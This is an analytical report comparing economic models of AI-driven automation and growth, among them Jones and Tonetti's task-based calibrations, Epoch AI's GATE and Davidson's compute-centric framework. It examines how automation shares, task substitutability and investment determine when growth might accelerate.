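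Better machines might therefore have been enough, even without automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti test this with a counterfactual in which the set of automated tasks stays as it was in 1950, while machines, people and other productivity improve at their historical rates. Tractors keep getting better, for example, but machines don't take over any tasks that people did in 1950.

If machines had kept improving but only at a fixed set of tasks, productivity growth would have been lower by at least 1.0 percentage points a year, or 87 percent of the total. Those tasks would have become so cheap that spending on them dwindled, which is Baumol's cost disease again. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, so machines would still have been improving by several percent a year but adding little to growth.

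The losses are smaller in the individual sectors, at 50 percent in retail and software, 57 percent in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers. This is partly because the freeze in these sectors starts only in 1987, so the lost growth has less time to build up. Agriculture loses only 28 percent even though its freeze starts in 1950. Capital already earns about two thirds of farm income, so its share has further to fall before better machines stop adding to growth.

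The counterfactual assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even if no one could put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti don't think this is realistic, and present the counterfactual as an accounting exercise. Still, it gives some support to a pessimistic idea in Jones's slides, that electricity, engines and computers never sped up growth because growth would have slowed without them.

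### If the measured rate is too high

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate and keep σ at 0.3, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The maximum contribution from people and other productivity rises from −0.1 points to 1.1, which is nearly all of the growth in total factor productivity. In software, the minimum gap turns negative.

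The March paper does not report the effect on the frozen economy. In the January slides, the minimum loss at σ = 0.5 falls from 134 percent of productivity growth to 45 percent. A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have declined without further automation. The result looks much weaker at σ = 0.3. A gap of 0.1 points, multiplied by a capital share of at most 42 percent, is about 0.04 points a year, so the minimum loss could be less than 4 percent of productivity growth (the author's own arithmetic).

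Changing σ weakens the result less than an error in x, because only the effect of σ has a limit. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation still removes at least 57 percent of productivity growth. In the growth equation, 1/(1 − σ) can't fall below 1 for any possible σ, so automation at 1.7 percent a year always adds at least 1.7 points to growth.

The claim that automation caused most of American growth depends on a chatbot's reading of economic history, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The explanation for steady growth is less sensitive to such an error. If tasks were automated at half the measured rate throughout, the automated share rose from 33 percent to 64 percent instead of 81, and automation added 1.2 percentage points a year to growth instead of 2.4, but there would still be no reason for growth to speed up.

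### From 81 to 99 percent

At the historical pace, further automation would be slow and uneventful. Machines did 81 percent of all tasks in 2023, which left 19 percent for people. If people's share fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take ln(19)/0.017, or about 173 years, to reach 1 percent. The automated share would reach 90 percent in about 2061, 95 percent around 2101 and 99 percent in 2196.

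If people and other productivity also keep to their historical rates, output per worker grows by 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.7/0.7, or about 2.3 percent a year, throughout. By 2196, output per worker would be more than 50 times today's level, and people would do one task in a hundred. Because the growth rate stays the same, an economist couldn't tell from growth statistics alone whether machines were doing 81 percent of the work or 98 percent.

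This assumes that x stays at its past level. Bayesian Investor objects that the data behind the estimate end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show AI's effects. In Bayesian Investor's view, AI became a general-purpose technology about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, but it hasn't yet been used at a large enough scale to show up in such statistics.

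The objection is good, and it is consistent with the growth equation because it is about the future value of x. If AI raised x from 1.7 to 2.7 percent a year and capital's share held steady, growth would rise by 1.4 points, to about 3.8 percent. The rise would be the same whether machines were doing 81 percent or 95 percent of tasks at the time.

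## When does growth speed up in models fitted to past automation?

At the historical pace of automation, machines won't do 99 percent of all tasks until 2196. But automation should itself raise that pace. A richer economy can pay for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over tasks faster. Jones and Tonetti put this loop into a model, fit it to American data and run it forward from 2020. Growth accelerates in both of their calibrations. The acceleration would be obvious within a decade if all machines improved as fast as computers have, but would take most of a century to become obvious if machines kept improving at their usual pace.

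### How the model picks the next task

Imagine all tasks lined up from 0 to 1, with the ones that suit machines best at the start. A machine's productivity at task i, relative to a person's, is

Q^θ · f(i)

Q is the economy's stock of ideas, and θ measures how much more those ideas help machines than people. The function f(i) decreases further along the line, where tasks are harder for machines. A firm automates a task once this ratio reaches r/w, the cost of renting a machine divided by a worker's wage. This is the same comparison of output per dollar as Zeira's. Machines do every task up to the one where machines and people cost the same per unit of output, and people do the rest.

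This boundary moves along the line as new ideas make machines better and rising wages make people more expensive. How far a given improvement or wage rise moves it depends on how steeply f falls. Over the later part of the line, f(i) is close to (1 − i)^μ, with μ = 3.46. Jones and Tonetti chose this steepness so that the model roughly reproduces capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023, given the automated shares that ChatGPT estimated for those years.

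A μ of 3.46 means that halving the tasks left to people takes an 11-fold improvement in machines relative to people, after allowing for what each costs (2^3.46 is 11). When capital's share is steady, wages rise relative to machine rents at the same rate as capital per worker, so the automation rate is

x = (rate at which machines gain on people + growth in capital per worker) / μ

With machines gaining 3.6 percentage points a year and capital per worker growing about 2.3 percent a year, x is (3.6 + 2.3)/3.46, or 1.7 percent, which is the historical rate. The 11-fold improvement then takes about 41 years.

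Ideas come from research, which receives a fixed share of output. New ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so research spending has to grow 3 percent a year to keep that stock growing at 1 percent. In the calibration based on past experience, 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 4 percent better at their tasks and people half a percent better. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods automates research too. Jones and Tonetti call the resulting loop a flywheel.

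### Three possible endings

American history can show how quickly f falls over the first four fifths of the line, but not how it behaves over the last few percent. Jones and Tonetti therefore model three futures that differ only in a tiny constant added to f.

If the constant is positive, machines have some ability even at the last task, so they take over all tasks by some finite date. Output then depends on machines alone, machines build more machines, and each generation is better than the last. Growth explodes, and capital's share of income rises to 100 percent.

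If the constant is negative, machines can never do some tasks, and Jones and Tonetti set the share of such tasks at 3 percent. They suggest jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Capital's share eventually falls to zero, and growth drops to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

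In the baseline, the constant is zero. Machines cannot do the last task, but every task before it is eventually automated, so the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share settles at around 36 percent. Growth can level off at a high rate or explode, depending on how strong the feedback is.

### If AI continues the past

One calibration uses the history of American private business, in which machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. Growth continues to rise towards a long-run rate that Jones and Tonetti put at 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly.

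The growth and income figures are slightly inconsistent. Income rises from 3 percent above trend in 2040 to 13 percent above it in 2060, which requires growth to average nearly 2.5 percent between those years. So growth probably reaches 2.5 percent a couple of decades before 2075, though this makes little difference to the overall result.

Even this small acceleration may not all come from automation. In the simulation, Jones and Tonetti let the unexplained drag of 0.6 points a year from their historical accounts fade slowly to zero. Removing the drag completely would add 0.6 points to growth, more than the whole rise from 2 to 2.5 percent. They don't say how fast it fades, so the fade could account for a little of the acceleration by 2075 or most of it.

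### If everything improves like computers

The other calibration treats AI as a break with the past. Machines throughout the economy gain 9.5 points a year on people, as they did in the computer industry. At first, they take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In his May slides, Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

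Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a mathematical limit, of course. It means that the model has stopped describing a possible economy, presumably because it leaves out land, energy and everything else that machines can't multiply.)

Jones and Tonetti report growth rates for these years but not automated shares, which can be estimated from the growth rates using the growth equation. Subtracting 0.5 points from the growth rate for people's own improvement and multiplying the result by 0.7 (1 − σ) gives roughly the automation rate. The shares in the table are this report's estimates. They start from 80 percent in 2020 and use a constant 1.7 percent a year for private business.

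| Calibration | Year | Growth per person | Automated share of all tasks | Share of people's 2020 tasks since automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2020 | 2.0% | 80% | 0% |
| Private business | 2075 | 2.5% | 92% | 61% |
| Computers | 2020 | 4.2% | 80% | 0% |
| Computers | 2030 | 6.1% | 87% | 33% |
| Computers | 2040 | 9.6% | 92% | 60% |

In this model, no single automated share marks the point at which growth speeds up. Machines do about 92 percent of all tasks in both the second row and the last, yet the economy grows almost four times as fast in one as in the other. At 80 percent, growth is already twice as fast in the computer calibration, before machines take over any more tasks. In that calibration, growth reaches 5 percent a year when machines do about 84 percent of all tasks, 10 percent at a little over 92 percent, and 30 percent at very roughly 98 percent. If machines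 improve more slowly, growth is much lower at the same shares.

The last column matters for comparing this model with others. On the broadest count, the economy has to go from 80 to 92 percent automated before growth nears 10 percent, which means automating 60 percent of the work that people did in 2020. Growth of 6 percent requires automating only a third of that work.

The calendar dates shouldn't be taken literally, because the computer calibration has growth jumping to 4.2 percent in 2020 and American income per person has grown much more slowly than that since. It's better to count years from when machines begin to improve at the faster pace. Growth then approaches 10 percent after about 20 years, and income becomes infinite after a little under 40.

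The computer calibration uses the speed at which the computer industry's machines improved but leaves out the 9 percentage points of growth that automation doesn't explain, so growth starts at 4.2 percent, not 15. Jones and Tonetti therefore exaggerate when they describe the calibration as effectively making the whole economy grow like the computer industry.

### Why the endings look alike for 75 years

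In the private-business calibration, whether machines can eventually do everything makes no visible difference until about 2100, because the constant that separates the three endings is so small. To put the last 3 percent of tasks permanently out of reach, Jones and Tonetti have to subtract only about 0.000005 from f. At today's level of automation, f is about 0.003, some 600 times larger.

The next table compares permanent bottlenecks with the baseline. It shows how much worse machines are at the next task in line and how long they take to catch up if they gain 3.6 points a year on people (the author's own arithmetic).

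| Automated share of all tasks | Machines' handicap at the next task | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.2% | 17 days |
| 90% | 1.6% | 5 months |
| 95% | 17% | 5 years |
| 96% | 37% | 13 years |
| 97% | 100% | for ever |

At 1.7 percent a year, machines reach 95 percent of tasks around 2100. Until then, the permanent barrier delays automation by a few years at most. Afterwards the paths diverge quickly. Jones's February slides, which use the model's January version, show income at about 2.5 times its old trend in 2100. At the next marked date, some decades later, it is 7.8 times trend with permanent bottlenecks, 13.6 times in the baseline and 52 times with full automation. By the same rough method, machines in the computer calibration reach 95 percent of tasks in the late 2040s, so the differences between the paths matter much sooner.

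If machines improve at their historical pace, economic data from the next few decades wouldn't show whether the economy will eventually explode or stagnate, because the growth rate in 2075 is practically the same in both cases. This assumes that the tasks machines can never do are last in line to be automated. If people always had to do some of the tasks that are next in line today, the barrier would show up in the data straight away.

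### How much the numbers have moved

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its figures have changed with each version, as they warned on the title page of the January version.

| Version | σ | Income above trend in 2040 | In 2060 | In 2080 | Growth in 2040, computer calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | 55% | not included |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 35% | 9.6% |
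| May 2026 slides | not given | 4% | 15% | 38% | 13.0% |

The January version had a single calibration, in which machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Jones and Tonetti reported that growth eventually reached at least 5 percent a year in every scenario. In a February talk, they described the result as explosive growth delayed by 75 years, and estimated that income would become infinite in about two centuries even with full automation. The computer calibration, added in March, cut the time to infinite income to less than 40 years.

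In Jones's May slides, growth is 4.7 percent at the start of the computer calibration and 7.3 percent by 2030. By 2040, income is 3.2 times its old trend, up from 2.4 times in the March version. A version of the paper that Bayesian Investor discussed in July also has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, with σ at 0.2. The faster growth is a little surprising, because a lower σ means tighter bottlenecks. The likely reason is that changing σ also changes the other parameters needed to match American history, so it isn't safe to infer the effect of σ by comparing versions.

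These revisions are small compared with the gap between the calibrations. The calibration that continues past trends gives a gain of 13, 15 or 19 percent for 2060, depending on the version, while in the computer calibration income becomes infinite around that date.

### Must the last tasks be the slowest?

The results so far all depend on the long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, and in particular on the 11-fold improvement that each halving requires. Two critics argue that general-purpose AI may not follow this pattern.

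Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that the model has nothing particularly "AI" about it and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Coey, writing on 11 March about the January version, suggests several ways to update it.

One change to the model would be to let inventors choose what to work on. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. In reality, a good machine would earn the most at the tasks that hold up production, so inventors should concentrate on those. This is partly right, but inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and μ is estimated from those years, so it already includes some of the effect. Coey's point matters only if AI makes research easier to direct than it used to be, which may well be true.

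Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third way of doing tasks, alongside ordinary machines and people. Firms could invest in more of them, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. But the model already lets a machine completely replace a person at any task it does well enough. Digital workers would change the results only if they were good at the tasks where f is low, which amounts to assuming that f falls less steeply.

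A third suggestion is that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines would also make people better at those tasks. The model assumes that people improve by only half a percent a year. Each extra percentage point of human improvement adds a full point to growth, and if some tasks always need people, the rate of human improvement also determines the rate to which growth eventually falls. A nurse whose output rose 3 percent a year thanks to AI would still be a bottleneck, but a much less serious one.

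Coey's remaining doubts are about research, where AI might make ideas easier to find or improve itself directly. He gives no numbers for any of this and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes almost all of the disagreement to robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person to arrive around the end of this decade, while the slow calibration implies that they won't arrive until the 2040s or later. On this view, by about 2030 AI would do better than people at whichever of the supposedly hard-to-automate tasks the economy needs to grow.

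The main evidence is a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. Bayesian Investor claims that this pattern will extend to physical work, because robot software can already learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more data and computing power, while the hardware needs only ordinary engineering. This is the weakest step in the argument, because ordinary engineering can easily take a decade, and METR's graph doesn't measure how long it takes to design a durable robot hand and manufacture it by the million.

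Under the growth equation, with σ at 0.3 and a steady capital share, the forecast growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks every year (the author's own arithmetic). That is ten times the historical rate and more than four times the starting rate in the computer calibration.

Jones and Tonetti's best available reply to the view that AI will be far faster than earlier machines is the computer calibration, which they published 18 days after Coey's post. In it, machines improve nearly three times as fast relative to people, and the growth explosion still takes about four decades. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture of both.

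That answers only part of the objection. The computer calibration makes machines improve faster but keeps the same tail, so each halving of human tasks still takes an 11-fold improvement, though at first this takes about 17 years instead of 41. Bayesian Investor's claim is about the shape of the tail. A robot that can learn any job a person can learn doesn't need to become 11 times better to get from plumbing to roofing. If μ were half as large, each halving would take only a 3.3-fold improvement, and if f were flat over the remaining tasks, they would all become worth automating at about the same time.

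Jones and Tonetti fitted μ to an economy that went from 33 to 81 percent automated with machines that each did one job or a few, and then extended the curve over the last 19 percent. Past data can't show whether that extension is right. The true curve could be flatter, for the reason Bayesian Investor gives, or steeper, if customers or the law require a person to do the remaining work.

### "The vast majority of the weak links"

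In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he says automation must first remove "the vast majority of the weak links".

How demanding Jones's "vast majority" is depends on which tasks are counted. Machines already do about four fifths of the tasks people once did by hand, which most people would call a vast majority, and growth hasn't accelerated. In the computer calibration, growth is near 10 percent once machines have taken over 60 percent of the work people did in 2020, which is a majority but not a vast one. Jones's phrase fits explosive growth best. By the rough estimate above, growth reaches 30 percent a year when machines have taken over about nine tenths of the tasks people did in 2020.

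Reaching 60 percent is also necessary but not sufficient for growth to speed up. In the private-business calibration, machines take over that share by 2075, but growth is only 2.5 percent.

In his May slides, Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of how slowly the last weak links are automated. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars raced in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that changes can be just as large if they take 30 years instead of 5.

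## Why do models driven by computing power find fast growth at 30 percent automation?

In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, machines have to take over about 60 percent of the work people did in 2020 before growth nears 10 percent a year. In GATE, Epoch AI's model, the world economy grows more than twice that fast at about 30 percent automation. In both models, tasks are complements, and people move to the remaining tasks when machines take over theirs. But in GATE, the pace of automation depends on how much computing power the world buys, and the world starts buying an enormous amount in the first year.

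### From investment to digital workers

GATE simulates a feedback loop between investment in AI and world output. Each year the world spends part of its output, which starts at $110 trillion, on AI chips and on research into better chips and software. That spending raises effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Some of the effective compute trains AI systems, and more training lets them do more tasks. The rest runs the trained systems as digital workers. Their work raises output, which leaves more to invest the following year.

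The *GATE* paper includes several factors that slow the first step. About 30 percent of the world's AI chips break down or go out of date every year. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, while better software makes existing chips more useful too. Research gets harder as hardware and software improve, and both eventually reach limits. Buying chips quickly is also expensive, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings, adding as much computing power in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price of the chips (calculated for this report from the paper's formula).

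Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. GATE arranges tasks from easy to hard and assumes that, past a certain point, every tenfold increase in effective training compute unlocks the same number of them. With the default settings, the rule works out as

automated share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6)/5.9

C is the effective compute used in training, counted in single arithmetic operations. The share starts at 10 percent because computers already did some of the work in 2025. It stays there until C reaches about 10^30.6, then rises by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase, and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5. That end point comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of how much computation general intelligence takes, which she based on comparisons with human brains and evolution. The estimate is very uncertain, and GATE's users can set the end point anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

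AI systems can also do harder tasks if they have more time to think, and in GATE extra thinking time can substitute for up to about 300 times more training. So 30 percent automation requires a training run about 5,000 times as large as the largest at the start of 2025, counting software improvements (again the author's own arithmetic).

Running compute determines how many digital workers each task gets. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and a billion times more for the hardest, so the early tasks need very little compute. Suppose training has gone far enough for AI to do the easiest 30 percent of tasks with the least possible running compute, and the world's 2025 running compute is spread evenly over them. Each of those tasks would then get about 80 times as much labour as each task left to people. Automated tasks in GATE are therefore close to free, at least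 the early ones, so the formulas for free tasks should give a fair idea of how the model behaves.

All this human and digital labour combines into a single labour input, T, which goes into the formula for output:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. A is the general level of technology, which stays constant, so growth can come only from more labour of either kind or more capital. The substitution parameter between tasks, ρ, is −0.65, so σ is about 0.61, roughly in the middle of the range of published estimates that the paper uses.

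In these models, a single planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner knows exactly how automation will unfold and chooses the path that makes people best off over time. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI to do all their work a few years sooner is worth a huge amount, and the planner invests heavily to achieve it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the planner's AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. By the GATE paper's rough estimate, the major AI firms actually spent about $200 billion on computing power in 2024.

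### Growth above 20 percent

On this default path, Potlogea and Ho find that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires between 50 and 70 percent automation. They had expected GATE to produce explosive growth at some point, but were surprised by effects this large well before full automation.

The modelers don't believe the dates their model produces. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They draw a qualitative lesson instead, that large accelerations happen more easily than they used to think.

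The redeployment formula roughly explains the 20 percent. The arithmetic in this paragraph and the next is this report's own. At σ = 0.61, making 30 percent of tasks free and moving everyone to the other 70 percent multiplies the labour input by (1/0.7)^(1/0.39), or about 2.5. If that takes five years, the labour input grows by 20 percent a year. Output may grow more slowly, because the labour input has an exponent of 0.65. With no new capital, output rises only 1.8-fold, or 12 percent a year. If capital grows as fast as output, output also rises 2.5-fold, or 20 percent a year.

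But GATE's tasks are 10 percent automated at the start. Going from 10 to 30 percent multiplies the labour input by only 1.9, which over five years means growth of 9 to 14 percent a year. For growth of 20 percent a year, machines must take over 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year if capital keeps pace, and 11 percent if capital doesn't grow. At those rates, the automated share goes from 10 to 30 percent in two to four years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year in American private business.

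Potlogea and Ho's figures come from a single simulated path, on which growth at any moment depends on how fast the automated share is rising. If the planner bought chips more slowly, growth at 30 percent automation would be lower, so 30 percent is not a threshold for fast growth.

Potlogea and Ho also ran a more pessimistic version with three optional settings. In the first, the planner undervalues research tenfold, to mimic firms that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. In the second, the planner assigns a 50 percent chance to automation stalling at 30 percent of tasks. In the third, displaced workers stay idle. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

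The idle workers probably account for most of the difference. The first two settings cut the planner's initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still very large. But if displaced workers stay idle, each percentage point of the automation rate adds only 1.5 points to labour input growth instead of 2.5. At an unchanged pace of automation, that alone would reduce growth from 20 percent to about 12 (the author's own arithmetic).

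### Tighter bottlenecks

GATE's default ρ assumes weaker bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of −2.33. Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerates greatly even with much tighter bottlenecks, and they call Baumol effects "overrated". The next table is a rough check that uses the level formulas, not GATE itself. It shows what happens when 30 percent of tasks become free over five years and capital keeps pace (the author's own arithmetic).

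| ρ | σ | Labour input, workers redeployed | Growth a year | Labour input, workers idle | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.5 times | 20% | 1.7 times | 12% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 times | 15% | 1.4 times | 7% |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.7 times | 11% | 1.2 times | 3% |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.5 times | 9% | 1.1 times | 1% |

Potlogea and Ho are right that Baumol effects are overrated, but only if displaced workers can change jobs fairly quickly, for example from accounting to nursing. If they can, growth is 9 percent a year even at ρ = −5, the lowest value in GATE's range, because redeployment multiplies the labour input by at least 1/0.7 at any value of ρ. When workers can't move, tight bottlenecks nearly wipe out the acceleration. Potlogea and Ho's more pessimistic run keeps workers idle but leaves ρ at −0.65, so it doesn't test idle workers together with tighter bottlenecks, the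 combination that would hurt growth most.

Results at extreme values of ρ also need care because GATE finds the planner's best path by repeatedly improving a trial solution, which can go wrong when tasks are very strong complements. Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether it persists.

### The model that came before GATE

The link between training compute and the share of tasks AI can automate comes from an earlier model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could make the switch profitably within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson guessed that training AI to automate all cognitive tasks would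 take about 10,000 times more effective compute than training it to automate 20 percent, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed possible. In the median simulation, going from 20 percent to all tasks took about three years.

Davidson's model has no planner. It assumes that once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, the world "wakes up" and investment grows at rates loosely based on past booms, such as American defence research after the Second World War. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky", but they are much closer to how firms behave than a $25 trillion spending spree.

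Davidson also gives a simple range for how much automation raises output. If AI takes over a fraction x of tasks and does only as much of each as people do of theirs, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x), because people have fewer tasks to cover. With unlimited AI, the factor is

(1/(1 − x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The redeployment formula applies here too. At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating 20 percent of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.2 to 2, automating 50 percent by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating 75 percent by a factor of 4 to about 60. The size of the increase within each range depends on how many copies of the AI the economy can run.

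In the median simulation results, world output doubles every 21 years a decade before AI can do everything, which is roughly normal. Five years before that point, it doubles every 8.4 years, and two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, which is growth of 33 percent a year. Growth therefore becomes explosive before full automation in this model too, but only shortly before. Davidson warns that these growth rates are too high because the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and using it.

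Capital is a further limit. Davidson guesses that output would rise about sixfold if AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantities but the economy had no additional machines or buildings. Jones and Tonetti's warm-up calculation for cognitive work gave an increase of 18 percent. Part of the gap is due to σ and to redeployment, but the two sources also define "cognitive" differently. Davidson includes anything the human brain does, even a plumber making sense of what he sees under the sink, so his definition covers much of what people do in manual jobs.

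### Automation that stops early

Davidson assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. A forum post, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, drops that assumption. Some jobs may stay with people because the law protects them or because customers prefer a human. For example, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges when the start-up DoNotPay planned to have GPT-4 tell a lawyer what to say in court.

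The post reruns Davidson's model with a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever automate. The table's last column, which is this report's addition, shows the largest factor by which automation could multiply output under Davidson's simple formula. The formula leaves out capital, so the column is only a rough guide to the full model.

| Ceiling on automation | Peak growth a year | Years of double-digit growth | Most that output could multiply by |
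|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | none | 2 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 5 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 16 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 125 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 8,000 |
| 100% | 85% | 2037 onwards | unlimited |

With any ceiling on automation below 100 percent, growth eventually falls back, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when some tasks always need people. At a 95 percent ceiling, the economy first grows at double-digit rates for nearly half a century, because the supply of digital workers keeps expanding long after the last automatable task is automated, and output can rise very far before the human tasks limit it. At a 40 percent ceiling, output has much less room to rise, and the fast growth ends in about five years.

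The forum post's results are milder than GATE's at low shares of automation. With automation capped at 40 percent, growth peaks at 12 percent, whereas growth in GATE's default run is already above 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. The forum post's economy approaches its cap at the pace of Davidson's investment boom, which is slower than GATE's.

The post also includes a scenario in which half of all tasks are much harder to automate, and automating that whole group takes a billion times more compute. Full automation then comes 41 years after double-digit growth begins, compared with 5 years in the baseline, but growth still peaks at 37 percent a year. Hard tasks like these keep growth slow in Jones and Tonetti's model. They have less effect here because effective compute grows so much, and because automating the easier half of tasks is enough to start a boom.

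### What GATE leaves out

Epoch acknowledges that GATE is too cautious in some ways, because it has no technical progress outside AI and doesn't let AI speed up research in other fields. Epoch also lists several ways the model is too optimistic, and the most important may be that it leaves out the need for robots. In its post launching GATE, Epoch says the model lets software replace people at every task, though in practice AI will often need equipment as well. If half of human work is physical, as Jones and Tonetti roughly assume, and AI without robots can do only the other half, then automating 30 percent of human tasks means automating 60 percent of the cognitive ones.

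GATE also leaves out data, regulation, the time firms take to adopt new tools, and any market power that might lead an AI company to restrict supply. The GATE paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. GATE's automated share starts to rise only near the top of that range, although better software would supply part of the effective compute needed.

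The investment figure is the hardest to explain away. GATE's planner puts $25 trillion a year into AI, more than a hundred times what the AI firms had been spending. Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons for the gap: firms can't capture all the benefits, they may fear future taxes and regulation, or physical tasks may cost more to automate than GATE assumes. The model could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which reason matters most, but they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. It seems at least as reasonable to take it as evidence against growth as fast as GATE predicts, since the model's early growth comes from this investment.

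Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called it impressive and recommended publication. His main criticism is that it keeps ρ fixed. AI that does routine work for an expert today makes the expert more valuable, but a later version might supervise or replace her. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. The table of bottlenecks above suggests that this problem is serious mainly where people can't change jobs.

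He also points out that GATE's list of tasks is fixed. If AI creates new work for people, such as taking part in trials of the many drugs it designs, the automated share will rise more slowly than the model predicts. And he isn't convinced that private firms do too little AI research, which the gloomier run assumes, because firms ignore some of the dangers of their research as well as some of its benefits to others.

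He disagrees outright only with the idea that an economy can accumulate digital workers. He thinks it accumulates algorithms and chips, and that the "workers" are programs people switch on and off. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't change the numbers.

### Putting the answers on one scale

GATE's 30 percent is roughly a share of the tasks people do today, though it includes 10 percent that computers had already automated. Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks people once did by hand, and machines did 81 percent of those by 2023. If AI automates 30 percent of the remaining 19 percent, the total rises to about 87 percent. If it automates 50 to 70 percent of the remainder, the total rises to between 90 and 94 percent. Adjusting for the 10 percent already automated in GATE lowers these figures a little, as in the next table.

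All the conversions in the table are the author's own calculations. They are approximate because they apply an American automated share to a model of the world economy.

| Simulation | Growth a year | Share on the model's own count | Share of people's recent tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | above 20% | 30% | 22% | 85% |
| GATE, all three gloomier settings | 12% | 40% | 33% | 87% |
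| GATE, default | above 30% | 50–70% | 44–67% | 89–94% |
| Computer calibration | 6% | 87% | 33% | 87% |
| Computer calibration | nearly 10% | 92% | 60% | 92% |
| Computer calibration | 30% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears. On the broadest count, GATE's 85 percent fits Jones's phrase, "the vast majority of the weak links". The two models' thresholds for explosive growth, 89 to 94 percent and about 98 percent, sound close.

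The results for GATE and the computer calibration differ more than the last column suggests, because that column compresses all of today's human work into 19 percentage points. In GATE, explosive growth requires automating roughly half to two thirds of the tasks people have recently done, compared with nine tenths in the computer calibration. When a third of those tasks are automated, GATE's economy grows twice as fast as the computer calibration's, even with the more pessimistic settings.

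The speed of automation, x, and σ explain the remaining gap, because automation adds x/(1 − σ) to growth in the growth equation. The next table, calculated for this report, mixes the two models' assumptions and has capital keep pace throughout.

| Automation rate (x) | Growth from automation, σ = 0.3 | Growth from automation, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, American history | 2% | 4% |
| 4%, computer calibration with a third of people's tasks automated | 6% | 11% |
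| 7.2%, the pace GATE needs for 20% growth | 11% | 20% |

The computer calibration gives 6 percent growth. Switching to GATE's σ raises that to 11 percent, as does switching to GATE's speed of automation, and making both changes raises it to 20 percent. Speed and σ therefore matter about equally relative to the computer calibration, but speed matters much more relative to American history, because machines would have to take over human work about four times as fast as they used to, while the change in σ less than doubles growth.

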